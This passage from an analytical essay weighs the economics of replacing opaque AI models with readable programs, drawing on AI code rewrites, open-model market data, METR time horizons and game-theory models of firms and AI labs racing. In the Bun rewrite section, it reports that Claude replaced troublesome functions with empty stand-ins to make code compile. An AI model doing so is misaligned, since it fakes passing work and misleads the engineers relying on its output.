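In advertising, L might be the forgone profit on a sale that a better prediction would have won. Averages can mislead because a faulty rule misfires on every case that matches it. An artifact's errors may therefore all fall on one group of customers and do more harm than the same number scattered at random. An engineer who can see the pattern can correct the rule, which lowers e_a for later cases.

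### Hybrid systems

Suppose the artifact in a hybrid system looks at every case and passes a share q of them to the model. Let d be its extra error rate on the cases it keeps. The hybrid is cheaper than using the model for everything when

n[(1 − q)(m − L·d) − a] > F.

At a loss of $2 per error, the artifact in the table never recovers its cost. If the program instead hands off a fifth of the cases, including most of those it would get wrong, and makes only one extra error per thousand on the rest, the net saving is 0.8 × (2 cents − 0.2 cents), or 1.44 cents a case. This hybrid repays the $20,000 after about 1.4 million cases, and it would still save money at any loss below $20 per error.

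All of this depends on the program handing off the right cases. If it handed off a random fifth, it would still make one extra error per hundred of the remaining cases, and at $2 per error the hybrid would save nothing. The email program can easily hand off a message that matches none of its rules. A question about refund policy that matches the rule for returns is harder to catch, because nothing indicates that the match is wrong.

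The deployer also has to decide how doubtful a case must be before the model gets it. Passing a case on is worthwhile when

L(p_a − p_m) > m,

where p_a and p_m are the chances that the artifact and the model get that particular case wrong. With a loss of $1 and a price of two cents, the model should take any case where it would cut the chance of error by more than two percentage points. If the price falls to half a cent, half a point is enough. A better model lowers p_m and so has the same effect. A firm that keeps adjusting this threshold sensibly will send more and more of its cases to the black box, and may end up having switched back without anyone deciding to.

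Counting cases can also exaggerate how much of the work the artifact does. If an insurer receives 80 claims for broken windscreens at $300 each and 20 for injuries at $20,000 each, a program that settles all the windscreen claims handles 80% of the cases but only about 6% of the money. This pattern is probably common in insurance and law, because large or disputed claims tend to need judgement. It is less likely with emails, since a badly worded message is usually worth no more than a clear one.

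In some hybrids, the model runs first. The system that Trooskens and colleagues built works this way on badly scanned invoices. Each of these invoices needs a model call, so much of the computing saving disappears. But the model can do only limited damage, and an accountant can still read the rules that decide who gets paid.

### Software that AI models write

Ordinary software is by far the largest class of artifacts that frontier models now produce. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he had Claude translate all of Bun, a program he created, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun runs JavaScript code and has over 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was testing his employer's product.

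He began with a three-hour conversation about how to express Zig patterns in Rust, which Claude turned into a written guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked through all 1,448 files. One copy translated each file, and two others looked for errors in the translation without seeing the first copy's reasoning. Further rounds fixed about 16,000 compilation errors and then test failures, until Bun passed its entire existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks on each operating system.

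Rewriting the 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. The rewrite fixed 128 bugs in the old version and introduced 19 known ones, all since fixed.

Sumner could not have read all of it in that time. The Rust version has since reached about 780,000 lines, and at five seconds a line, reading it once would take more than a thousand hours. He compared many passages side by side, and beyond that he checked that the reviewing copies of Claude were catching real mistakes. The code needed review, because when he asked for code that compiled, Claude at first replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. The program is readable in that an engineer can open any part and follow what it does, but tests and other AI models did most of the checking.

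GitHub has done something similar with the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the new version has over 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months. One engineer, Stephen Toub, drove most of the work with a team behind him, and estimates that it took around $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of his own time. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), he writes that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before coding agents. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the team replaced one component at a time, in 128 pull requests with automated tests and human review. This method is close to the one Segerie and Gédéon proposed for Constructability.

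Both projects had an advantage that many deployers lack. Engineer's Codex points out that the old program serves as a specification for the new one, so an agent can check its work, although the agent may miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. A new product has no such reference, and people often find out what it should do only by trying it. A firm replacing a black-box model with an artifact is somewhere between these two cases. If it has kept a year of the model's answers, it can run the new program on the same inputs and examine every disagreement. Without that examination, the program would copy the model's mistakes.

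These rewrites are good evidence that the build cost F is falling. They are much weaker evidence that code can displace black-box models, because in both cases new code replaced old code. The Copilot software passes a user's request to a language model and carries out the actions the model chooses. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version of Bun since June 2026. In each product, hundreds of thousands of lines of readable code surround a black-box model, and improving that code makes the model more useful.

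### What cheaper, weaker products earn

Artifacts are too new to have useful sales figures. The nearest evidence comes from open models, which anyone can download and run. These models are generally less capable than the closed models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell, but they cost much less.

Nagle and Yue studied traffic from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models and handles just under 1% of the market. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, at 16% of the price. They accounted for 21% of the tokens and 4% of the revenue. In one September week, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million through the service, while models from DeepSeek, the highest-earning developer of open models, brought in $76,000.

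Most of the difference between 21% and 4% comes from the price. If open models process 20.7% of the tokens at 15.7% of the closed price, their share of revenue should be

(0.207 × 0.157) / (0.207 × 0.157 + 0.793) ≈ 3.9%,

and the measured figure was 4.2%. Any company with enough hardware can host an open model. Sixteen hosts offered DeepSeek-V3, and competition between them pushed its price towards cost, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Revenue would be an even worse guide to artifacts. A program that a firm owns and runs for almost nothing could do a great deal of work without appearing in anyone's sales.

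Usage is more informative. Products that scored 10% lower won only a fifth of the traffic, even at a sixth of the price. This seems to support the premise, but performance cannot be the whole explanation, because many users paid for a closed model when an open one both scored higher and cost less. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching in those cases alone would have saved $24.8 billion across the market in 2025, with other methods giving between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion. They suggest switching costs, trust in familiar brands and wariness of foreign models as possible reasons, but they cannot separate these with their data.

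That estimate is a large extrapolation from a small platform, and it treats any quality that the benchmarks miss as worthless. *What comes next with open models*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that many of the frontier models' most impressive gains over open ones do not show up on public benchmarks, as the leading laboratories move towards longer and more specialised tasks. Some of the customers who seemed to be overpaying may therefore have noticed a difference that GPQA did not measure.

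*The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a post on an investor's blog, has since put open models at 69.1% of the tokens on OpenRouter in a recent snapshot, more than three times their average share in 2025. If the price ratio had stayed the same, that would give them very roughly a quarter of the revenue. OpenRouter's customers have sought out a service that lets them change models easily, so a bank with a long contract and a staff trained on one product may behave quite differently. Even so, a weaker product can evidently win a large share of use if it is cheap and good enough.

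An artifact could take over valuable work without earning its maker much profit. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) fitted an economic model to data on published AI models and estimated that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs to the owner. It concludes that developers who publish must be counting on longer-term gains. Interconnects forecasts that a few frontier laboratories will resemble today's cloud computing giants, while open models will create more total value but spread it thinly over many firms. If artifacts follow the same pattern, most of their value will go to the firms that use them, and few companies will have much to gain from promoting them.

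The comparison with open models is only an analogy, because they are black boxes too. Although anyone can download the billions of numbers inside an open model, nobody can follow its reasoning from them. Open models also accept the same instructions and attempt the same range of tasks as closed models, so a user who switches gives up some accuracy but little generality. The figures show how buyers weigh performance against price, but not how much they would pay for readability or how large a discount they would want for a narrower range of tasks. Open models have also been catching up. On GPQA, the best open model took an average of 27 weeks to match the leading closed model in early 2024 and 13 weeks a year later. By contrast, the performance gap between a narrow artifact and black-box models tends to grow where clean data are plentiful.

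Open models may be a more serious rival to artifacts than frontier models are. If an open model does the job at 16% of the price, the two-cent call in the worked example costs about 0.3 cents. With the same accuracy gap, the artifact then saves money only if each error costs less than about 30 cents, instead of $2. The open model may make more mistakes than the frontier model, which would narrow the accuracy gap and restore part of the artifact's advantage.

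Nagle and Yue also give three estimates of 2025 spending on language models through programming interfaces: $35.1 billion, $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion. We can only guess what share of this paid for repeated sorting, labelling and extraction. If it was a quarter, artifacts could have saved at most $9 billion to $15 billion that year, before subtracting the cost of building them and of any extra errors. This estimate covers only computing bills. Taking over tasks that people still do by hand could be worth far more, because it would save wages.

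### How fast the generality gap moves

An artifact can do only what it could do when it was finished, while frontier models can do more each year. The best-known measure of that growth comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a paper from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The paper defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person typically needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, the best model tested had a horizon of about 50 minutes.

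METR's chart of these horizons showed them doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, some capabilities were still improving exponentially. A horizon that doubles every four months follows

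H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/4),

where H₀ is today's horizon and t is in months. Over a year, growth at that rate multiplies the horizon by eight. A firm that compared its artifact with a frontier model in January would be facing a very different alternative by December.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

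Horizons are also much longer on test tasks than at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal one and 41 times longer than Google's. For deployers with messy tasks, the generality gap is therefore probably smaller than METR's measure indicates, though it may still be growing quickly.

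METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and a model that can finish longer ones can also build and test more elaborate artifacts. A longer horizon therefore widens the range of work the black-box model can do, but it also makes a readable replacement easier to write, at least for jobs that a program can do at all.

Progress has been slower on work that is hard to check. The research group Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can verify answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. METR's latest tests included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real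 work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

The jobs least suited to artifacts are thus often jobs that black-box models cannot yet do alone either, which limits what a deployer gains by replacing an artifact with a model. But a model that cannot do a job alone can still produce a draft for an employee to correct, which an artifact built for another purpose cannot do. That is why many firms will pay for a frontier model. Once the email company has one for drafting replies, it can also use it to sort incoming messages for about a tenth of a cent each, without building anything.

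## When a firm gains by switching back to a black-box model

The break-even rule compares two systems inside one firm and treats its competitors' choices as fixed. But a lender's or an online shop's gain from switching back may depend on whether its rivals have switched too. The third premise is that a firm can capture the extra value of a black-box model by switching alone. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to test this premise.

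### Two firms and four payoffs

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race between two AI developers. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions at a cost of c or skips them, which costs nothing and makes the developer s times as fast (s > 1). They share a market worth b per round in proportion to their speeds.

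The same payoffs can describe two firms choosing between systems, if "safe" means keeping a transparent artifact in use and "unsafe" means switching to a black-box model. Customers pay the two firms a total of b in each round, which might be three months. The artifact costs its owner c more than the model would, including reviewers' wages, rebuilding and correcting extra errors. If only one firm switches, its better product wins s customers for every one its rival keeps.

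With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, a firm's payoffs are:

| | Rival keeps its artifact | Rival switches |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its artifact | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s+1) − c = 0.6 |
| Firm switches | sb/(s+1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

A firm's best response is the choice that earns it the most, given what its rival does. Here the best response is always to switch, which earns 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival doesn't switch, and 2 instead of 0.6 if it does. In an equilibrium, each firm is already making its best response, so neither has a reason to change. The only equilibrium in this table is for both firms to switch, and both are better off, since each earns 2 instead of the 1 it would earn if neither switched.

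Whatever its rival does, a firm gains 1.4 by switching. Of that, 1 is the cost c, which a firm with no competitors would save too. Only the remaining 0.4 comes from winning or keeping customers whom the two firms compete for. In general, those customers are worth

b(s − 1) / (2(s + 1)).

If the black-box model makes the product only 5% more attractive, the firm gains about 1.2% of the market by switching. In email sorting, customers cannot see which system is used, so s is close to 1 and competition gives the firm almost no extra reason to switch.

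Competition matters more when the artifact is the cheaper system, as it often is in computing costs. Suppose keeping it saves 0.2 a round instead of costing 1. Both firms then earn 2.2 if they keep their artifacts and 2 if they both switch. Each firm still switches, because switching earns it 2.4 instead of 2.2 if the other keeps its artifact, and 2 instead of 1.8 if the other switches. Each ends up with the same half of the market but higher costs. Both firms keep the artifact only if it saves more than 0.4 a round.

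The model's supplier can exploit this by raising its price. In the original example, it could charge up to 1.4 more a round before either firm went back to its artifact. Once the increase passed 1, both firms would earn less than if neither had switched. Competition between suppliers limits such increases, as it did for the open model DeepSeek-V3, but a deployer whose task requires the single best model has less protection.

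A firm that switches first is also unlikely to stay ahead for long, because its rival can usually buy the same model. The first firm earns 2.4 until the rival switches, and then both earn 2. In many markets, then, the third premise may be true of the first firm only briefly. But a rival that doesn't switch earns 0.6 instead of 2 for as long as it holds out.

### How much risk would stop a switch

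A black-box model can fail in unforeseen ways. Han and colleagues model this danger as a chance that a developer that skipped precautions loses everything it has earned. In a one-round version, suppose a firm that switches loses its payoff with probability p. Its expected payoff is then 2.4(1 − p) if its rival keeps the artifact and 2(1 − p) if its rival also switches.

Both firms do better by switching together than by keeping their artifacts if 2(1 − p) is more than 1, which means p is below 0.5. A firm gains by switching alone if 2.4(1 − p) is more than 1, so p must be below 0.583. If its rival has already switched, it gains by following as long as 2(1 − p) is more than 0.6, or p is below 0.7. This gives four ranges:

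| Chance of failure, p | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both switch, and both gain |
| 0.5 to 0.583 | Each switches, though both would do better not to |
| 0.583 to 0.7 | Each does what the other does |
| Above 0.7 | Neither switches |

The second range is a prisoner's dilemma. At p = 0.55, two firms that keep their artifacts earn 1 each, but either could earn 1.08 by switching alone. If both switch, they earn 0.9 each. The third range has two equilibria. At p = 0.65, a firm that switches alone earns only 0.84, so a firm whose rival keeps its artifact will keep its own. If the rival has switched, the firm earns 0.7 by switching too and 0.6 by keeping its artifact.

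These chances of failure are very high. On these figures, a firm with a one-in-ten chance of losing its income each quarter would still be right to switch. The familiar account, in which competition forces firms into a choice they all regret, applies only within a range eight percentage points wide. Over most of the scale below that range, firms prefer the black-box model.

Much of this depends on c, the cost of the artifact. If c is 0.1 instead of 1, the three thresholds fall from 50%, 58% and 70% to 5%, 21% and 25%, so much less danger is enough to keep the artifact in use. Competition also becomes a larger part of the problem, because the range in which both firms switch and regret it widens from 50–58% to 5–21%.

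A large prize for the winner widens that range further. In the full model, the race lasts many rounds, and the developer that finishes first takes a prize that can dwarf its income along the way. Developers copy whichever strategy has earned more, instead of working out best responses. When the prize is large enough, b and c no longer matter. Unsafe development then spreads although safety would serve everyone better if the risk is between

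1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s),

or between 33% and 78% for s = 1.5. Most deployers compete for customers every quarter and never reach a finishing line. The large-prize version fits a market that tends to end up with one dominant firm, such as online search.

### When others bear the harm

So far, failures have hurt only the firm that switched. But if one lender's black-box model turns out to have treated thousands of applicants unfairly, customers may lose faith in other lenders as well. Suppose any failure reduces both firms' payoffs to zero, and each firm that switches has an independent probability p of failure. If both switch, each has an expected payoff of 2(1 − p)², because both models have to work. Switching together is now better than keeping the artifacts only when p is below 0.293.

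Yet neither firm's best response changes. A firm cannot prevent its rival's failures, so it ignores them when it chooses, and it still switches alone at any p below 0.583. The range of p in which both firms switch and end up worse off is now more than three times as wide.

In other cases, the danger is the same whether one firm switches or both do. For example, both might use the same model with the same hidden fault, so that one public failure would shut down the whole line of business. Once its rival has switched, a firm gives up 1.4(1 − p) by not switching, without reducing the danger. It therefore follows its rival at any level of risk, and there is no longer a range in which a firm would hold out alone.

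| Who loses when a model fails | Both gain by switching | Each switches, and both lose by it | Each does what the other does | Neither switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The switcher only | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.583 | 0.583 to 0.7 | Above 0.7 |
| Both firms, with a separate risk from each switcher | Below 0.293 | 0.293 to 0.583 | 0.583 to 0.7 | Above 0.7 |
| Both firms, with one risk however many switch | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.583 | Above 0.583 | Never |

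Firms switch more readily when outsiders bear part of the harm. If a failure costs the firm half its payoff and its customers the other half, a firm that switches alone expects 2.4(1 − p/2). That is 1.2 even if failure is certain, compared with 1 for keeping the artifact. Both firms therefore switch at any level of risk. Unlike the firms in the prisoner's dilemma, they have no cause for regret, but their customers do, because once p passes 0.5, the customers lose more than the firms gain. Competition has little to do with this result, since a monopolist that could pass on half its losses would also switch more readily.

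### What models of AI races add

More elaborate models of the same conflict concern how fast laboratories develop AI, not which kind of system a firm deploys. The disaster in these models is usually a catastrophe that ends the industry or worse, so their probabilities and dates don't apply to email or lending. Their account of how firms respond to one another when each keeps the gain from taking a risk and others share the harm may still apply.

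*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

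If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of

μ / (en),

or 1 if that is smaller. With μ and e both at 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk altogether. Raising μ also helps, because skill then counts for more in the race and skimping on safety wins less. The equivalent for deployers is how much of a firm's success depends on the model. A bank that attracts customers with its interest rates and its branches gains little from a slightly better credit score.

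Enmity also falls if the winner shares its prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every team to give part of its winnings to good causes. If the teams pledge half and regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, they behave as though enmity had fallen by three eighths.

Armstrong and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams can see each other's capability. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. The more capable team always wins, but a close rival pushes it to cut its safety to Δ/e, where Δ is its lead.

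That result depends on the teams choosing only once. If firms meet repeatedly, information also lets each respond to what the other has done, which can keep artifacts in use where a single round would not. In the worked example at p = 0.55, where only the switcher bears the loss, suppose that a failure costs it one round's payoff, and that each firm keeps its artifact until it sees the other switch, then switches for good. The first firm to switch gains 0.08 a round until its rival notices and loses 0.1 a round afterwards. If it values each round's income 10% less than the previous round's, it profits from switching only if the rival takes at least eight rounds to notice, which is two years if each round lasts three months.

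Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work this out for two AI developers. At every moment, each developer chooses a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, the maximum. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. Whenever the leading developer's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster may strike that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. If λ is the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster, there are three cases:

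- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

The lower limit depends on α − β, the growth in profit when both firms advance together. The upper limit depends on α, the growth in profit when one firm advances alone. Restraint is therefore possible wherever it leaves both firms better off, but for it to be the only one of the two outcomes that can last, the danger must outweigh what a firm could gain by advancing alone.

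Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle case with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a danger of 0.9, which lies between the resulting limits of 0.5 and 1. Both firms would prefer restraint. But if one has a small lead and its rival is certain to race, the leader earns about 1.5% less by slowing down than by racing at once. Even with its costs and fears unchanged, a firm may race or hold back depending on what it expects its rival to do.

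Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. In another version of the model, rivals can't see a developer's new capabilities until it deploys them, after a fixed delay. By the time its rival can react, a firm that secretly speeds up has a lead of (1 − g) times the delay, and it keeps that lead. Restraint fails whatever the delay when the danger is low, lasts only if the delay is short when the danger is moderate, and can last whatever the delay when the danger is high.

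Deployers may find it even easier than AI developers do to hide what they are doing. A developer eventually has to release a model to earn money from it, whereas an insurer can run a black-box model behind the same claims form for years. Unless someone can inspect the insurer's systems, its rivals may assume it has switched to a black-box model and do the same.

The outcome depends on trust as well as information. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies firms that cannot resume development once they stop. When the shared danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops, as in the last row of the table above. If each firm also strongly suspects that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. The paper opens with remarks from January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would favour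 a pause if all his competitors paused, and answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement."

Unlike these firms, a deployer can keep the old program on file and return to it if a rival turns out not to have switched, so a mistaken guess does it less harm.

### What one firm's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up development and how much a single laboratory could change that. The model covers three laboratories during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe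 at any laboratory ruins all three.

Takeoff lasts 18 months when the three laboratories race, but 69 months under a common rule that sets the same research share for all of them to maximise their joint profits. Laboratories move faster in a race because each counts only the third of the added danger that it bears itself, and leaves out the rest, which falls on the other two. Each also gains by taking the prize from its rivals, although who wins makes no difference to the group as a whole.

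Gan measures these pressures by how much an extra month's delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept it. Danger here means cumulative hazard, the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the takeoff period. The threshold for N laboratories is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the contest rewards speed, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to earn. With three laboratories, this comes to 8.3% a month. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 points, the uncounted danger for 0.5, and the contest for the other 7.5. Under the common rule, the threshold is just 0.25%.

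If only one of the three laboratories adopts the research share that the common rule would set, it cuts its capability research from 50% of its computing power to 0.06%, while its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, whereas it would fall to 6% if all three followed the rule. The laboratory acting alone achieves 27% of the reduction that the rule would.

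Several of these numbers are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% starting risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend 50% on capability research. With a starting risk of 25%, the common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points rather than 69. The comparison between one laboratory and all three is more useful than any single figure, though it also depends on the assumed prize.

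If the danger is industry-wide, a firm that keeps its readable system while others switch can do very little to prevent it. For example, one lender among hundreds can't do much to stop a general loss of trust in automated lending. But many failures of deployed systems affect only the firm that made the mistake and its customers. In those cases, a lender and its customers benefit fully when a readable system helps it avoid a failure, whatever other lenders choose.

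Gan also considers what would happen if every laboratory published its findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and the race would slow to the pace of the common rule. Equal access to a frontier model may instead speed up switching. No deployer can stay ahead for long when all can buy the same model, but a firm that does not adopt it falls behind, whereas every laboratory in Gan's model benefits automatically from a published finding.

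### How people and language models play

These models all assume that firms either calculate their best choice or imitate successful firms. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave by having about 340 participants race in pairs. The payoffs in each round were 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2, as in the worked example. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. After five rounds, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. The player in front when it ended won 100 points but could lose everything, with a probability that rose with their share of unsafe choices to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The player behind faced no such risk.

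How safely people played did not differ significantly between a maximum risk of 60% and one of 90%, although the researchers had predicted safer play at 90%. A separate measure of people's appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. In an unplanned analysis, the most reliable predictor was the opponent's previous move, and the odds of an unsafe reply nearly doubled if that move was unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also seemed to take more risks, although the evidence was weaker.

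The size of the prize may explain much of the risk-taking. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays safe, one unsafe choice is enough to win by half a step. Even when the maximum chance of losing everything is set at 90%, a single unsafe choice carries only a 10% chance. The expected payoff is about 99 points, compared with 59 for always playing safe. By contrast, few deployers could win a whole market by having the better product for one quarter.

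In August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game and compared them with these participants. The shares of unsafe choices in the first five rounds varied widely:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

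GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but the players differed greatly in how they chose, which the averages don't show. The researchers sorted all the races into eleven typical patterns of play. People's races fell into all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three cautious ones. People and Claude Sonnet 5 responded mainly to the opponent's previous move. GPT-5-nano responded most to the gap between the players, and two of the Gemini models responded most to the assigned level of risk.

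These results are weak evidence about strategy, because a language model can choose moves without working out where they lead. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Its choices also depended on wording. When the letters P and Q stood for the two moves, the story around the game affected its play only if P meant "safe".

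The human results are more relevant to deployers, though the participants were individuals playing for points, not managers with budgets and lawyers. If managers also react mainly to a rival's last move, one prominent firm's switch could lead others to switch before anyone has measured the accuracy gap. The same habit could lead firms to keep their artifacts if the leading firms in their industry visibly keep theirs.

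### What the developer would give up

The companies that build frontier models have their own reasons to oppose design-time use. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Willison (2026), the AI policy writer Dean Ball says that a developer spends an enormous sum on training a frontier model and earns much of it back in the first few months of general sales, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Ball was objecting to government limits on releasing new models, and wrote that each week of delay was "eating into the narrow window" for recovering the cost. He may have a stake in the matter, since an AI newsletter, The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to June 27, 2026* (2026), calls him "OpenAI's own".

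GPT-5's finances support Ball's point. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that OpenAI kept about 30% of GPT-5's revenue after computing costs (its gross margin). GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading product for four months, which was probably too short to recover what the company had spent on research and development in the four months before launch. If general sales could not cover that cost, sales for design work alone would fall much further short.

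The token savings that Trooskens and colleagues measured over a thousand uses would cut a developer's income from that work by about 98% if it bills by the token.

A developer could instead try to charge what the program is worth to the customer. A program that saves a company 1.5 cents on each of ten million emails is worth $150,000, less the cost of specifying and checking the code. But the developer could charge close to that only if no competitor's model could write a similar program. For routine work, several competitors' models probably can, and the customer needs to buy the program only once.

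The developer could more easily lower the price of using the model directly. With a gross margin of 30%, it could cut the price of a two-cent call to 1.4 cents and still cover its computing costs. In the earlier example, where the artifact makes one extra error per hundred cases, the artifact would then save money only if each error cost less than $1.40, down from $2. A deployer that loses $1.50 per error would have a reason to switch back to the model, even though neither system had become more accurate.

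## What happened in fields that had readable systems and a stronger opaque rival

Organisations in several fields have had to choose between a readable system and a stronger opaque one. People wrote most of the readable systems by hand, so they are not transparent artifacts in the strict sense, and a frontier model might have written better ones. But these organisations faced the same temptation as the firms in the game-theory models.

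### Chess

Stockfish is a free chess engine maintained by volunteers. It looks ahead through possible moves and uses an evaluation function to score the positions it reaches. Until 2020, that function was ordinary code. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, experts built it from chess concepts and tuned it through test games. On 6 August 2020, the project added a small neural network, trained on millions of scored positions, to do the same job.

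Chess programmers measure strength in Elo points. A player who is d points stronger than an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, counting a draw as half. In 60,000 fast games, the version with the network was 93 points stronger than the version without it, which means it scored 63%. With eight processor threads and twice the time, the lead was 89 points.

Stockfish became a hybrid the same day. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020) records a change that used the network only when the two sides had roughly equal material. The old code was faster on most computers, so Stockfish still used it for lopsided positions, where precision matters less.

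The old code's share of the work then shrank. By 2023 it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, which corresponds to a score of only 19% against it. The maintainers had hoped the code might supply useful inputs to the network or the search, but it never did, and they deleted it in July 2023. According to Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, the note that accompanied the change, the old code made up roughly a quarter of the engine's code and was still worth about 2 Elo points. In one test of 100,000 games, the version without it scored 49.7%.

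The maintainers therefore accepted a slightly weaker engine to avoid the upkeep. A hybrid system has the same weakness when its readable half handles few cases, because someone has to maintain all of that half's code even if it rarely runs.

In version 16.1, the Stockfish team gave the lopsided positions to a second, smaller network. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, retired that network too, and the engine got stronger in the positions where it had been weak. The search is still ordinary code, so a programmer can follow how the engine reached a position, but not why the network scored it as it did.

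The developer of ShashChess, a related engine, objected that the old evaluation could help people improve at chess, and kept it in ShashChess for a handicap mode that imitates human opponents. In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), the forum users syzygy and Corbit suggested in response that anyone who wanted the code could maintain a separate version, and syzygy added that the point of improving Stockfish was to improve Stockfish. Readability had some value for teaching, but it did not help Stockfish compete, which was the project's goal.

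In their Constructability proposal, Segerie and Gédéon cite the older Stockfish engine as a favourable precedent, noting that it gained more than 700 Elo points before 2020 while its code stayed about the same length. A player with that advantage would score 98% against the weaker one, so readable software can improve a great deal without becoming unmanageable, although some of the gain probably came from better search. But by the time they wrote in 2024, the project had already deleted the readable evaluation. Stockfish is therefore good evidence that people can build strong readable systems, but not that they will keep them.

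### Web search

Amit Singhal, who led Google's search engine until 2016, was wary of machine learning. *AI Is Transforming Google Search. The Rest of the Web Is Next* (business.mega.mu, 2016) quotes Edmond Lau, a former member of the search team, who gave two reasons. It was hard to explain why a learned system ranked one result above another, and hard to adjust the system directly to give some factor more weight. Google's advertising team adopted neural networks while the search team held back.

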